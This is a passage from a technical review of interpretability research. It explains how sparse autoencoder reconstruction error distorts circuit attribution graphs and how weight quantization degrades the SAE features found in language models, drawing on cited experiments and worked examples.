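| SAE decoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimized for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
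| Difference between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variance (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. They also tested a small denoising network whose true features they knew. In that network, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The values for language models may be too low because the candidate directions only approximate the models' features.

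SAE directions can have little effect on their own, as in the earlier experiment, and still have more effect than their mixtures, though the difference is modest. If a model is equally sensitive to k perpendicular directions, a disturbance spread evenly over them must be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a disturbance along just one to cross the threshold. At p = 2.28, that is 4 percent longer for two directions. The formula gives 29 percent for 60 directions, but nobody has tested it with that many.

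Covariance-matched noise does not capture this effect, since a covariance matrix does not record whether each error is concentrated in a few features or spread across many. This omission made little difference in GPT-2 small, where differences between real activations, which should consist of a few hundred features, did about as much harm as Gaussian noise. SAE errors could be concentrated in fewer features.

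Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may reflect another kind of learned robustness. For instance, real activations may lie near a curved surface, and the network may push small deviations back toward it. In that case, the preference for certain directions would remain but would not be evidence of error correction.

These newer experiments all test single directions or pairs of directions. No one appears to have published a comparison between an SAE's whole reconstruction error and covariance-matched noise in any model newer than GPT-2, so the evidence for direction as the main cause of the harm still comes from one small model from 2019.

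## How correlated error misleads circuit analysis

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behavior, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges estimate how much one node contributes to another. When the nodes are SAE latents, the graph must also account for the SAE's reconstruction error e. Researchers usually add an error node that carries e, so the latents and the error add up to the model's real activation. The graph's output then equals the model's output, however large e is. The contributions assigned to individual nodes can still be wrong when e depends on the signal.

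### How researchers build the graphs

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) write each activation as x = x̂ + e and treat every latent's coefficient and every error vector, at each token position, as a node. They then choose a number to explain, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is" after the prompt "The teacher". A node's indirect effect is the change in this number when the model runs on "The teacher" but the node is given the value it has on "The teachers".

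One run per node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. The estimate that takes the least compute, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a node's value by the gradient of the chosen number with respect to that node. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the nodes. Because it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, they instead used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the node's two values. The circuit consists of the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold.

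*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds attribution graphs, each of which explains how a model processes one prompt. It replaces SAEs with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the paper's cross-layer transcoders, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, the method freezes the normalization denominators and the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It also freezes the errors, which are the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoders' reconstructions.

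With all this fixed, one latent affects the next only through linear steps. The weight of an edge is the source latent's coefficient times the combined strength of all the linear paths from its decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. The weights of the edges into a latent add up exactly to the value its encoder computes before applying the threshold. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

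Error nodes in an attribution graph have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so Ameisen and colleagues say they "pop out of nowhere". This amounts to assuming that the error e would stay the same if a researcher changed the signal. If the error were conditionally unbiased, its response to such a change would average to zero, and holding it fixed would add noise but no bias. But SAEs and transcoders are deterministic, and the responses of their errors need not average to zero.

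### A two-feature example

Suppose an activation contains two features along perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂, so that x = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂. The strengths f₁ and f₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A later layer outputs f₁ + f₂. The SAE has a single latent, whose coefficient is exactly f₁.

Squared-error training then chooses the decoder direction. Since f₂ rises on average by 0.6 when f₁ rises by 1, the best direction is d₁ + 0.6·d₂, a case of feature hedging. This gives

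x̂ = f₁·(d₁ + 0.6·d₂)

e = (f₂ − 0.6·f₁)·d₂

The graph attributes 1.6·f₁ to the latent and f₂ − 0.6·f₁ to the error node. These attributions always add up to f₁ + f₂, but they are wrong whenever f₁ is not zero.

| f₁ | f₂ | Latent's share | Error node's share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

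In the first row, feature 2 is absent and feature 1 produces the whole output. In the graph, the latent contributes 1.6 and the unexplained error contributes −0.6. Removing feature 1 from the activation would lower the output from 1 to 0. Ablating the latent while the error stays frozen lowers it from 1 to −0.6, a change of 1.6 instead of 1.0. The changes differ because removing feature 1 would also take the error from −0.6·d₂ to zero, which would add 0.6 back to the output.

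Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias. The output does tend to be 1.6 higher when f₁ is higher by 1, but part of that increase comes from f₂, which tends to be higher too. The 1.6 therefore overstates what feature 1 contributes by itself. The graph's prediction is right only for interventions that also move f₂ by 0.6 whenever they move f₁ by 1.

A decoder direction of d₁ would give the correct shares, f₁ for the latent and f₂ for the error node. But its mean squared error would be 1 instead of 0.64, and its error would correlate at 0.6 with the latent's coefficient, while a least-squares decoder always leaves error that is uncorrelated with the coefficient. So in this example, the training objective rules out the decoder that assigns causes correctly.

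The second row of the table is the most misleading. Feature 2 supplies 0.6 of the output, but the graph shows all of that as coming from the latent, and the graph looks complete because the error node is zero.

### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues measured how much their circuits depend on error nodes in the small open model Pythia-70M and in Gemma 2 2B. The models had to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each circuit, they set every node outside it to that node's average value and recorded how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. This score, called faithfulness, is 1 for the intact model and 0 when every node is set to its average. They evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit because early nodes respond to specific words, and the prompts used to find the circuits contained different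 words from those used to test them.

About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma were enough for more than half of the performance. Some of those were error nodes, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number like a latent. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the models and limited how faithful even large circuits could be. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. Similarly, Gurnee found a smaller gap between SAE error and random noise for attention outputs than for the residual stream.

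Marks and colleagues also did the reverse, ablating nodes in the circuit and leaving the rest of each model intact. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the models' performance even with all the SAE errors in place, so the errors alone are evidently not enough to perform the task.

Neither test would detect the mistake in the two-feature example. Suppose f₁ is 1 on half of the test prompts and −1 on the other half, the correct answer has the same sign as f₁, and f₂ averages 0.6·f₁ as it did in training. The model's average preference for the correct answer is 1.6. The latent alone also gives 1.6, a perfect faithfulness of 1. Ablating the latent leaves an average of 0, which suggests that the latent is responsible for the whole preference. But removing feature 1 alone would leave an average of 0.6 from feature 2.

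The problem would show up in the test if the correlation were different in the test prompts. If f₂ averaged zero in those prompts, the model's preference would be 1.0 and the latent's would still be 1.6, giving a seemingly impossible faithfulness of 1.6.

The circuits that people read are also much less complete than the largest ones in these tests. For sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb, Marks and colleagues kept the circuits small enough to label every node by hand. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit had 223, each with a faithfulness of 0.21.

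### How much influence starts in error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues first tried running a model on its transcoders' outputs with no error correction. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million latents, the most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer research model on 50 percent of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, but errors accumulate because those in early layers disturb the inputs of later ones. Adding the errors back as constants makes the match perfect, but Ameisen and colleagues stress that the corrected model may still use different mechanisms from the original.

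Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both use the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes along paths from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from latents or tokens, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

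For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were as follows.

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting in error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

Cross-layer and separate transcoders lose about the same share to errors at each step, but the loss compounds along a path. If every step keeps 80 percent, two steps keep 64 percent and four keep 41 percent. On another prompt, the average path from tokens to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. Shorter paths therefore seem to explain most of the cross-layer advantage on the "telephone" prompt.

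The shorter paths may misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen latents and, further on, Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph collapsed the Copenhagen chain into latents at layer 1 and did not show the reinforcement. If the model uses that reinforcement, the cross-layer graph gets the mechanism wrong for reasons unrelated to the size of its error nodes.

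These scores measure how large the error nodes are, not whether the latents' shares are right. In the first row of the two-feature table, the feature missing from the SAE doesn't occur in the prompt, yet completeness is 0.73 because the latent has 1.6 of the total absolute influence of 2.2. In the second row, completeness is 1 even though the missing feature supplies more than a third of the output.

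When error nodes are large, the reader can at least see that the graph is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Hanna and colleagues caution that graphs dominated by error nodes may miss important mechanisms.

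### Latents that enter and leave the selection

In the two-feature example, the latent's coefficient changes smoothly with the signal. With a TopK SAE, coefficients also jump when latents enter or leave the top k. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies how these jumps affect attribution graphs. The experiments use SAEs on the residual stream at two neighboring layers of a Pythia model. Li scales down or removes one latent at the earlier layer, lets the model compute the next layer, and compares the change in that layer's SAE coefficients with the change a graph predicts.

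A standard attribution graph treats the set of active latents as fixed during an intervention. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted on average for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the coefficients. Li's margin graph predicts the change in every latent's value, including inactive latents, and then reselects the k largest values. On the main pair, from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficient change from 74 to 12 percent of the true change.

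The better coefficients nevertheless gave a worse account of the model, because a small change in an activation can cause a large change in its reconstruction. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps one latent, and latents A and B have perpendicular directions and values of 1.01 and 0.99. An intervention swaps the values, which moves the activation by only 0.03. The reconstruction changes from 1.01 of A to 1.01 of B, a move of 1.43, and the error changes from 0.99 of B to 0.99 of A, a move of 1.40 in the opposite direction. These two moves nearly cancel, because the reconstruction and the error add up to the activation. If the error is frozen, nothing offsets the reconstruction's move of 1.43.

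In the public TopK SAEs, the decoded change from just the latents that entered or left the active set had a median size 1.25 to 1.72 times that of the change in the model's activation. Inside the model, the change in the SAE's error cancels the excess. For a ReLU SAE, whose coefficients pass through zero without a jump, the ratio was 0.045.

Freezing the error is a poor approximation for the ReLU SAE too. The change in the SAE's full decoded output accounted for a median of 38 percent of the change in the model's activation, measured along the direction in which the activation moved, and the change in the error accounted for the other 62 percent. The same SAE explained 78 percent of the variance of the activations, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well but still reconstruct their response to an intervention poorly.

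Li then tested whether the predicted coefficients also predict the model's behavior. In 200 prompts about subject-verb agreement, Li scaled each of the 16 active latents at the last token by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded the change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. The main comparison included the 4,893 of 9,600 interventions that changed that difference by at least 0.034. For each one, Li put the predicted coefficients into the next layer, kept the error at its pre-intervention value, and ran the rest of the model.

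| Coefficients at the next layer, with the old error | Mean error in the predicted logit change |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen entering latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The fourth row uses the exact new coefficients but keeps the error frozen, and the result is still worse than predicting that the intervention does nothing. In a check on other prompts, Li also updated the error, and the exact coefficients then reproduced the true effect almost perfectly, so the problem is the frozen error.

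The standard graph does best because a second flaw, omitting entering latents, partly compensates for the frozen error. Without those latents, the graph doesn't include the jumps that the frozen error fails to cancel. Adding the margin graph's entering latents to it raised the mean error from 0.146 to 0.247. Even so, the standard graph's error is only 38 percent lower than the error from predicting no change.

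Frozen errors distort predictions more over longer paths. One way to predict a latent's effect two layers later is to decode the predicted coefficient change at the middle layer and pass the result on. On layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-70M, this method's median coefficient error was 88 percent of the true change with the standard graph and 99.9 percent with the margin graph. With exact middle coefficients, the error was 99.6 percent, hardly better than predicting no change. Passing the activation change through both layers and using the SAE only at the end reduced the error to 5 percent. Li therefore recommends staying in the residual stream until the last layer.

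What counts as error also varies between SAEs. Li trained SAEs from six random starting points and tried to reconstruct the graph of one from that of another, writing each latent as a combination of the other SAE's latents. This recovered 85 percent of the graph's squared size with all of the other SAE's latents, but only 47 percent with just its active ones. Most of the lost part involved inactive latents just below the cutoff. Much of what one graph shows as interactions between latents would therefore belong to the error nodes in another graph of the same computation.

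Li's test of the model's output covers one task, one pair of SAEs and a model with 70 million parameters. Li also planned to test copying a repeated sequence, but the model was too bad at it. Cross-layer transcoders might behave differently because they approximate only the MLP outputs, so a change in one latent can still reach later layers directly through the residual stream. But the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, which Li did not test, use JumpReLU, which also makes coefficients jump.

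### What intervention tests can catch

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test by changing latents in the real model. Errors in the graph matter less if these tests catch the wrong causes it proposes. Many of the results are encouraging. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final digit 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent. These results would be unlikely if the graphs mostly reflected artifacts of frozen errors.

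But these tests change a latent by adding or subtracting its decoder direction, and that direction may be the source of the mistake. In the two-feature example, ablating the latent subtracts d₁ + 0.6·d₂ from the activation when f₁ is 1. The real model's output falls by 1.6, as the graph predicts. The experiment confirms the effect of the latent's direction, but a reader who takes the latent to stand for feature 1 still gets the wrong value for that feature's effect.

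Ameisen and colleagues point out a related limit. With attention patterns frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two latents, because the test and the graph calculate the same linear effect. If a graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the more informative test is whether C falls too.

The tests are also too coarse to check the size of an effect. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of latents together, checked the direction of the result and reported the range of layers in which the effect was largest. Setting latents to zero often changed the model's answer too little, so they used negative multiples of the original values instead. They suspect this is necessary because the perturbations capture the mechanisms only partially. Such tests can show that a path exists, but not whether its contribution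 is 1.6 or 1.0.

The agreement was weaker when they compared sizes. They applied the same perturbation to the real model and the version with frozen errors, then followed its effect through the layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and differed by about 40 percent in normalized squared error. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response, which they attribute partly to the frozen normalization.

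Li's agreement experiment is also an intervention test. It detected the frozen error at the later layer because it compared predicted and actual sizes. It could not have detected a misleading decoder direction at the earlier layer, because its reference intervention also subtracts that direction.

Changing the prompt instead of the latent avoids this weakness. For example, two prompts might both have f₂ = 0.6, with f₁ = 1 on the first and f₁ = 0 on the second. On the first prompt alone, the error node is zero, so it gives no sign of the problem. From the first prompt to the second, the latent's contribution falls by 1.6 and the error node's rises by 0.6, for the correct total change of −1.0. Marks and colleagues' method can expose the problem because it gives error nodes their values from the second prompt. If an error node's effect opposes a latent's effect, the graph may overstate the latent's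 effect. The method requires prompts that differ in only one relevant feature, which are easy to find for singular and plural nouns but much harder to find for something like a model's reason for refusing a request.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to avoid frozen errors is to build circuits from parts that need no reconstruction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses MLP neurons, the values inside an MLP layer just before it projects them back to the residual stream. Each layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the circuit needs no error nodes for these layers.

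Neurons had seemed impractical for circuit analysis because circuits needed so many of them. In Marks and colleagues' tests, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this size to the choice of units. The earlier comparison used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where nothing encourages features to line up with single coordinates. Inside the MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

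Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and SAE circuits with a different attribution method, RelP. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that give the same values on the prompt, then calculates gradients. The researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on the same agreement tasks, and ablating them removed nearly all of the performance. The SAE circuits in their comparison were no smaller at the same faithfulness, even though those circuits could include error terms as nodes.

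Ablating a neuron removes something that the model itself computed, without relying on a learned decoder direction. However, human raters in Marks and colleagues' study found neurons significantly less interpretable than SAE latents. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

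Labeling neurons can also repeat the mistake in the two-feature example. If a neuron responds to f₁ + 0.6·f₂ and its description mentions only feature 1, a reader will credit feature 1 with some of feature 2's effect. The neuron's connections to the rest of the model are still correct, so a better description can fix the explanation without a new graph. With an SAE, correcting the label would not correct the decoder direction or unfreeze the error.

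Neuron circuits share another limit with attribution graphs because RelP also holds attention patterns fixed when assigning credit. Both methods can trace what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues found that this can hide the main step of a computation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, their graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

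## Whether features found in a full-precision model survive weight quantization

Researchers usually find latents and circuits in a model at full precision, with 16 bits per weight. Many people run the same model with its weights rounded to eight or four bits. The rounding changes the activations of every layer, so a feature found in the original may be weaker, mixed with other features or missing in the rounded version.

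### An error fixed in advance

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Weight quantization leaves x alone and replaces W with a rounded matrix Ŵ, which gives the layer's output an error of

e = Wx − Ŵx = (W − Ŵ)x.

Weight quantization rounds the weights once, so W − Ŵ is the same for every input and the output error e = (W − Ŵ)x is linear in x. Suppose one output has the weights 0.62 and −0.37, which round to 0.6 and −0.4. Its error is 0.02x₁ + 0.03x₂, which is 0.05 when both inputs are 1 and 0.10 when both are 2. Rounding the activations would instead give a rounding error that is a sawtooth function of the activation.

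The rounding errors in a layer's weights often look random from weight to weight, but like the stored errors of stochastic rounding, they are the same for every input, so they do not average out over inputs. A feature that enters the layer along a direction d leaves along Wd with the full-precision weights W, and always along Ŵd with the quantized weights Ŵ.

Whether the error also correlates with the layer's output depends on how varied the inputs are. If they vary equally in k independent directions and the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights, the correlation for one output is typically about 1/√k in size, with a random sign. The size is about 0.016 for 4,096 directions and 0.32 for ten. In both cases, a linear regression on the layer's input x would predict the error perfectly.

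GPTQ, a widely used quantizer, exploits this linearity. According to *Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025), it tries to minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where X holds the layer's inputs on a sample of text. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Suppose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and rounding lowers the first weight by 0.3. GPTQ then raises the second weight by 0.27 before rounding it, which cuts the mean squared error caused by the first rounding from 0.09 to 0.017. But on an unusual input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the compensation raises the absolute error from 0.3 to 0.57.

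The choice of sample therefore matters, especially at low precision. Xiao and colleagues quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct to three bits with GPTQ and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It scored 52 percent when the sample came from the same benchmark and 17.5 percent when it came from general web text. At four bits, the scores were 65 and 63 percent.

### Why different quantizers fail on the same texts

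Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, measured how much quantization raised the loss on each of 10,000 web documents. They used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and several three- and four-bit methods. Across 50 pairs of methods, the increases had an average correlation of 0.82. They also compared the tenth of documents with the largest increases under each method. On average, 51 percent of the documents in either group were in both, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

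Different methods make different rounding errors, but for all of them, doubling a layer's input x doubles the output error (W − Ŵ)x. But Chang and colleagues found that the documents with the largest loss increases had unusually small residual stream activations. For three-bit methods, the average correlation between activation size in the final layer and the loss increase was between −0.66 and −0.80, depending on the model.

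They trace this reversal to normalization. Before an MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales each vector to a standard size and multiplies its entries by learned weights, which are often smallest for the entries that hold the largest outliers. A vector with few outliers therefore shrinks less and is larger when it reaches the quantized weights. In most of the later layers, the correlation between the size of the normalized input and the error in the MLP's output was above 0.6.

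Restoring the later layers' weights to 16 bits barely helped, because errors from earlier layers had already changed their inputs. If a layer receives x̃ instead of x, its total output error is

W(x − x̃) + (W − Ŵ)x̃.

The first term passes on earlier errors and the second adds a new one. Because of the nonlinear steps between layers, the accumulated error is no longer a linear function of the original activations, but the input text still determines it.

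### Reading a quantized model with a frozen SAE

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured how rounding a model's weights changes individual SAE latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. It used round-to-nearest, which rounds each weight separately without using sample text. All the weights that feed one output share a step size, which is the largest absolute value among them divided by 127 at eight bits (INT8) or by 7 at four bits (INT4).

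Duan ran the original and rounded models on identical Wikipedia text, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma, and encoded both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE. Duan compared only latents active on more than one token in a thousand, 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma, and correlated each latent's coefficients in the two versions across all tokens. Duan classed a latent as surviving if this correlation exceeded 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

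The table also gives the change in Gemma's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Precision | Gemma perplexity | Gemma survived | Gemma degraded | Gemma damaged | Pythia survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| INT7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
| INT6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
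| INT5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| INT4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

Half of Gemma's latents failed the test at six bits, although rounding changed the weights only slightly. The rounded weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals, which corresponds to an error of about 4.5 percent of the weights' norm.

Survival rates depend heavily on the layer and the cutoff. At six bits and a cutoff of 0.9, 99.95 percent of Pythia's latents survived at layer 2 but only 62 percent at layer 4, which is consistent with errors accumulating across layers. With a cutoff of 0.8 instead, the layer 4 rate is 80 percent, and with 0.95 it is 44 percent.

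### How perplexity improved while latents degraded

At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity fell by 5.6 percent while 18.7 percent of its latents degraded. Perplexity also fell by between 6.3 and 6.7 percent on each of five random subsets of the text, so the drop was not a sampling accident. Duan suggests that the rounding may act as mild regularization but does not establish a mechanism.

A fixed error in the weights can lower the loss on a text by chance. To a first approximation, the change in loss is the sum over all weights of each weight's change times the loss's gradient with respect to that weight. This sum can be positive or negative, and it is close to zero only if the weights are already nearly optimal for that text.

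Gemma seems to have performed far below its best in this test. Its perplexity before quantization was 459 when Duan split the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured 410 for the same model and call it anomalously high. They suspect that their short contexts caused this, but the smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 in the same study. Some other fault in the setup may have raised Gemma's perplexity, so seven-bit rounding might not lower it under normal conditions.

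The model's output had also changed more than its perplexity implied. The mean squared change in its logits was 0.62 at seven bits, compared with 0.18 at eight. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that came next, so gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. KL divergence between the two versions' predictions is never negative, so it would not have this problem. Duan's result is therefore evidence that perplexity is a poor check on latents, but not that latents can degrade while the model's behavior stays the same.

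### Which latents survive

To predict which latents would survive six-bit rounding, Duan used four statistics from the original model: how rarely a latent is active, its average coefficient, its peak coefficient, and the ratio of peak to average. Given one latent that survived and one that did not, the predictor ranked the survivor higher 92 percent of the time in Pythia (AUC 0.92) and 97 percent of the time in Gemma (AUC 0.97).

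A latent's peak coefficient was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Pythia, 13 percent of latents in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 96 percent in the quarter with the highest. In Gemma, the figures were 5 and 92 percent. This pattern would be expected if rounding adds a disturbance of roughly similar size to every latent. If the disturbance is uncorrelated with the latent's coefficient, the original and disturbed coefficients have a correlation above 0.9 only when the disturbance's standard deviation is less than 0.48 times the coefficient's. Weak latents are the first to exceed that limit because their coefficients vary less.

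Duan then compared rounding with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning about a sixth of the weights gave roughly the same perplexity as six-bit rounding. The latents that failed under either method overlapped by 86 percent in Pythia and 79 percent in Gemma. If the failures had been independent, the overlap would have been about 24 and 37 percent. The two methods' rankings of latents by damage had a correlation of 0.98 in both models.

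Frequently active latents were more vulnerable in both Duan's study and that of Borobia and colleagues, which covered only pruning. When Borobia and colleagues removed 30 percent of Gemma 3 1B's weights by magnitude pruning, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. But survival did not indicate importance, since removing a latent that survived changed the model's predictions by almost exactly as much as removing one that did not.

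### Moved or lost

A frozen SAE can't show whether quantization has removed a feature or only rotated it. Suppose quantization rotates two uncorrelated features of equal variance by 30 degrees within the plane they share. A latent that reads the first feature's old direction now receives 0.87 of that feature and 0.5 of the other. Its correlation with its old coefficient is 0.87, so the feature counts as degraded, although the activation has lost no information and a new SAE could read both features perfectly.

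Correlation can also miss a real change. If quantization halved a latent's coefficient on every token, the correlation would be 1 and the latent would count as surviving.

Training a new SAE on the compressed model introduces a different problem, because the latents also depend on the SAE's random seed. Borobia and colleagues matched latents between SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions. Only 1 to 4 percent of latents matched between two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, compared with 50 to 80 percent between SAEs trained on an original and a lightly pruned model. They used one seed as the reference for comparisons between models, so shared starting weights may explain part of this difference.

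Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) report in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that an SAE trained on the original Gemma 2 2B worked almost as well on a pruned version as an SAE trained on that version. They removed half of the weights with Wanda, which chooses weights to remove based on their size and the size of their inputs. But good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent kept its meaning. In the example above, two latents that can take either sign would reconstruct the rotated activation perfectly, because it stays in the same plane.

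The SAE's selection rule may also exaggerate the damage. Squared rounding error roughly quadruples with each bit removed, but the change in Gemma's latents grew more slowly at first. For the median latent, the original coefficient failed to predict 5.8 percent of the variance at eight bits, 9.8 percent at seven and 18.5 percent at six. Gemma's SAEs use JumpReLU, so a tiny disturbance that pushes a value across the threshold makes the coefficient jump by at least the threshold's height. Removing a bit roughly doubles the disturbance, which doubles the number of jumps but not their height, so their contribution to the squared change only doubles. If jumps explain the slow growth, part of the measured degradation comes from the SAE rather than the model.

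Round-to-nearest is also cruder than commonly used quantizers, which adjust the rounding using sample text or use a separate step size for each small group of weights. In the analogous case of pruning, Borobia and colleagues removed 30 percent of Gemma 2 2B's weights and found that 79 percent of latents survived with Wanda but only 21 percent with magnitude pruning.

More direct evidence comes from *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), which recalculated the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and it largely controls whether the model refuses. After quantization with LLM.int8() or AWQ, two widely used methods, the best refusal direction was at the same layer and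 token position as before, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.99 to 0.996, an angle of 5 to 8 degrees. After pruning, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90.

This direction is an easier case than a single latent because averaging over 128 requests of each kind cancels errors that differ between requests. Chhabra and Khalili also report a compression rate of 50 percent for every method, which means eight bits for 16-bit weights. The result may therefore not extend to four bits.

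### Degraded signals and broken components

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, asked whether two-bit models fail for the same reasons as four-bit models. They used GPTQ to quantize Llama 3.1 8B to four bits and to two bits, with a separate step size for each group of 128 weights, and tested both versions on facts such as the capital of a country. Of 7,777 prompts that the original model completed correctly, the four-bit version got 2,116 wrong and the two-bit version got nearly all wrong.

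To test whether the original mechanism was still in place, they copied single activations from the original model into the quantized ones. On prompts the four-bit model had failed, inserting the original model's activation at the last token of the subject's name, in an early layer, substantially raised the probability of the correct answer, so the later layers could evidently still use a good signal. Setting activations to zero also showed that the four-bit model relied on the same tokens and layers as the original. In the two-bit model, inserting the original activations at the subject had little effect, and no particular tokens or layers stood out as necessary.

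The MLP layers also differed between two-bit and four-bit quantization. Many of their neurons have a gate whose sign largely determines whether the neuron is active. At two bits, more than 30 percent of the gates changed sign, and the overlap between the most active 1 percent of neurons before and after quantization was about 0.1. At four bits, most of the active neurons stayed active, and the MLP outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals even on failed prompts.

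Zhou and colleagues call the four-bit failure signal degradation and the two-bit failure computation collapse. They could repair much of the four-bit failure without retraining. Keeping Llama's first two layers at eight bits recovered 68 percent of the failed answers, and amplifying the output of the layer with the most confident prediction raised this to 75 percent. In three other models, similar repairs recovered 64 to 81 percent. Nothing they tried without retraining repaired the two-bit models. Quantizing only Llama's first layer to two bits lost a third of the answers the four-bit model had kept.

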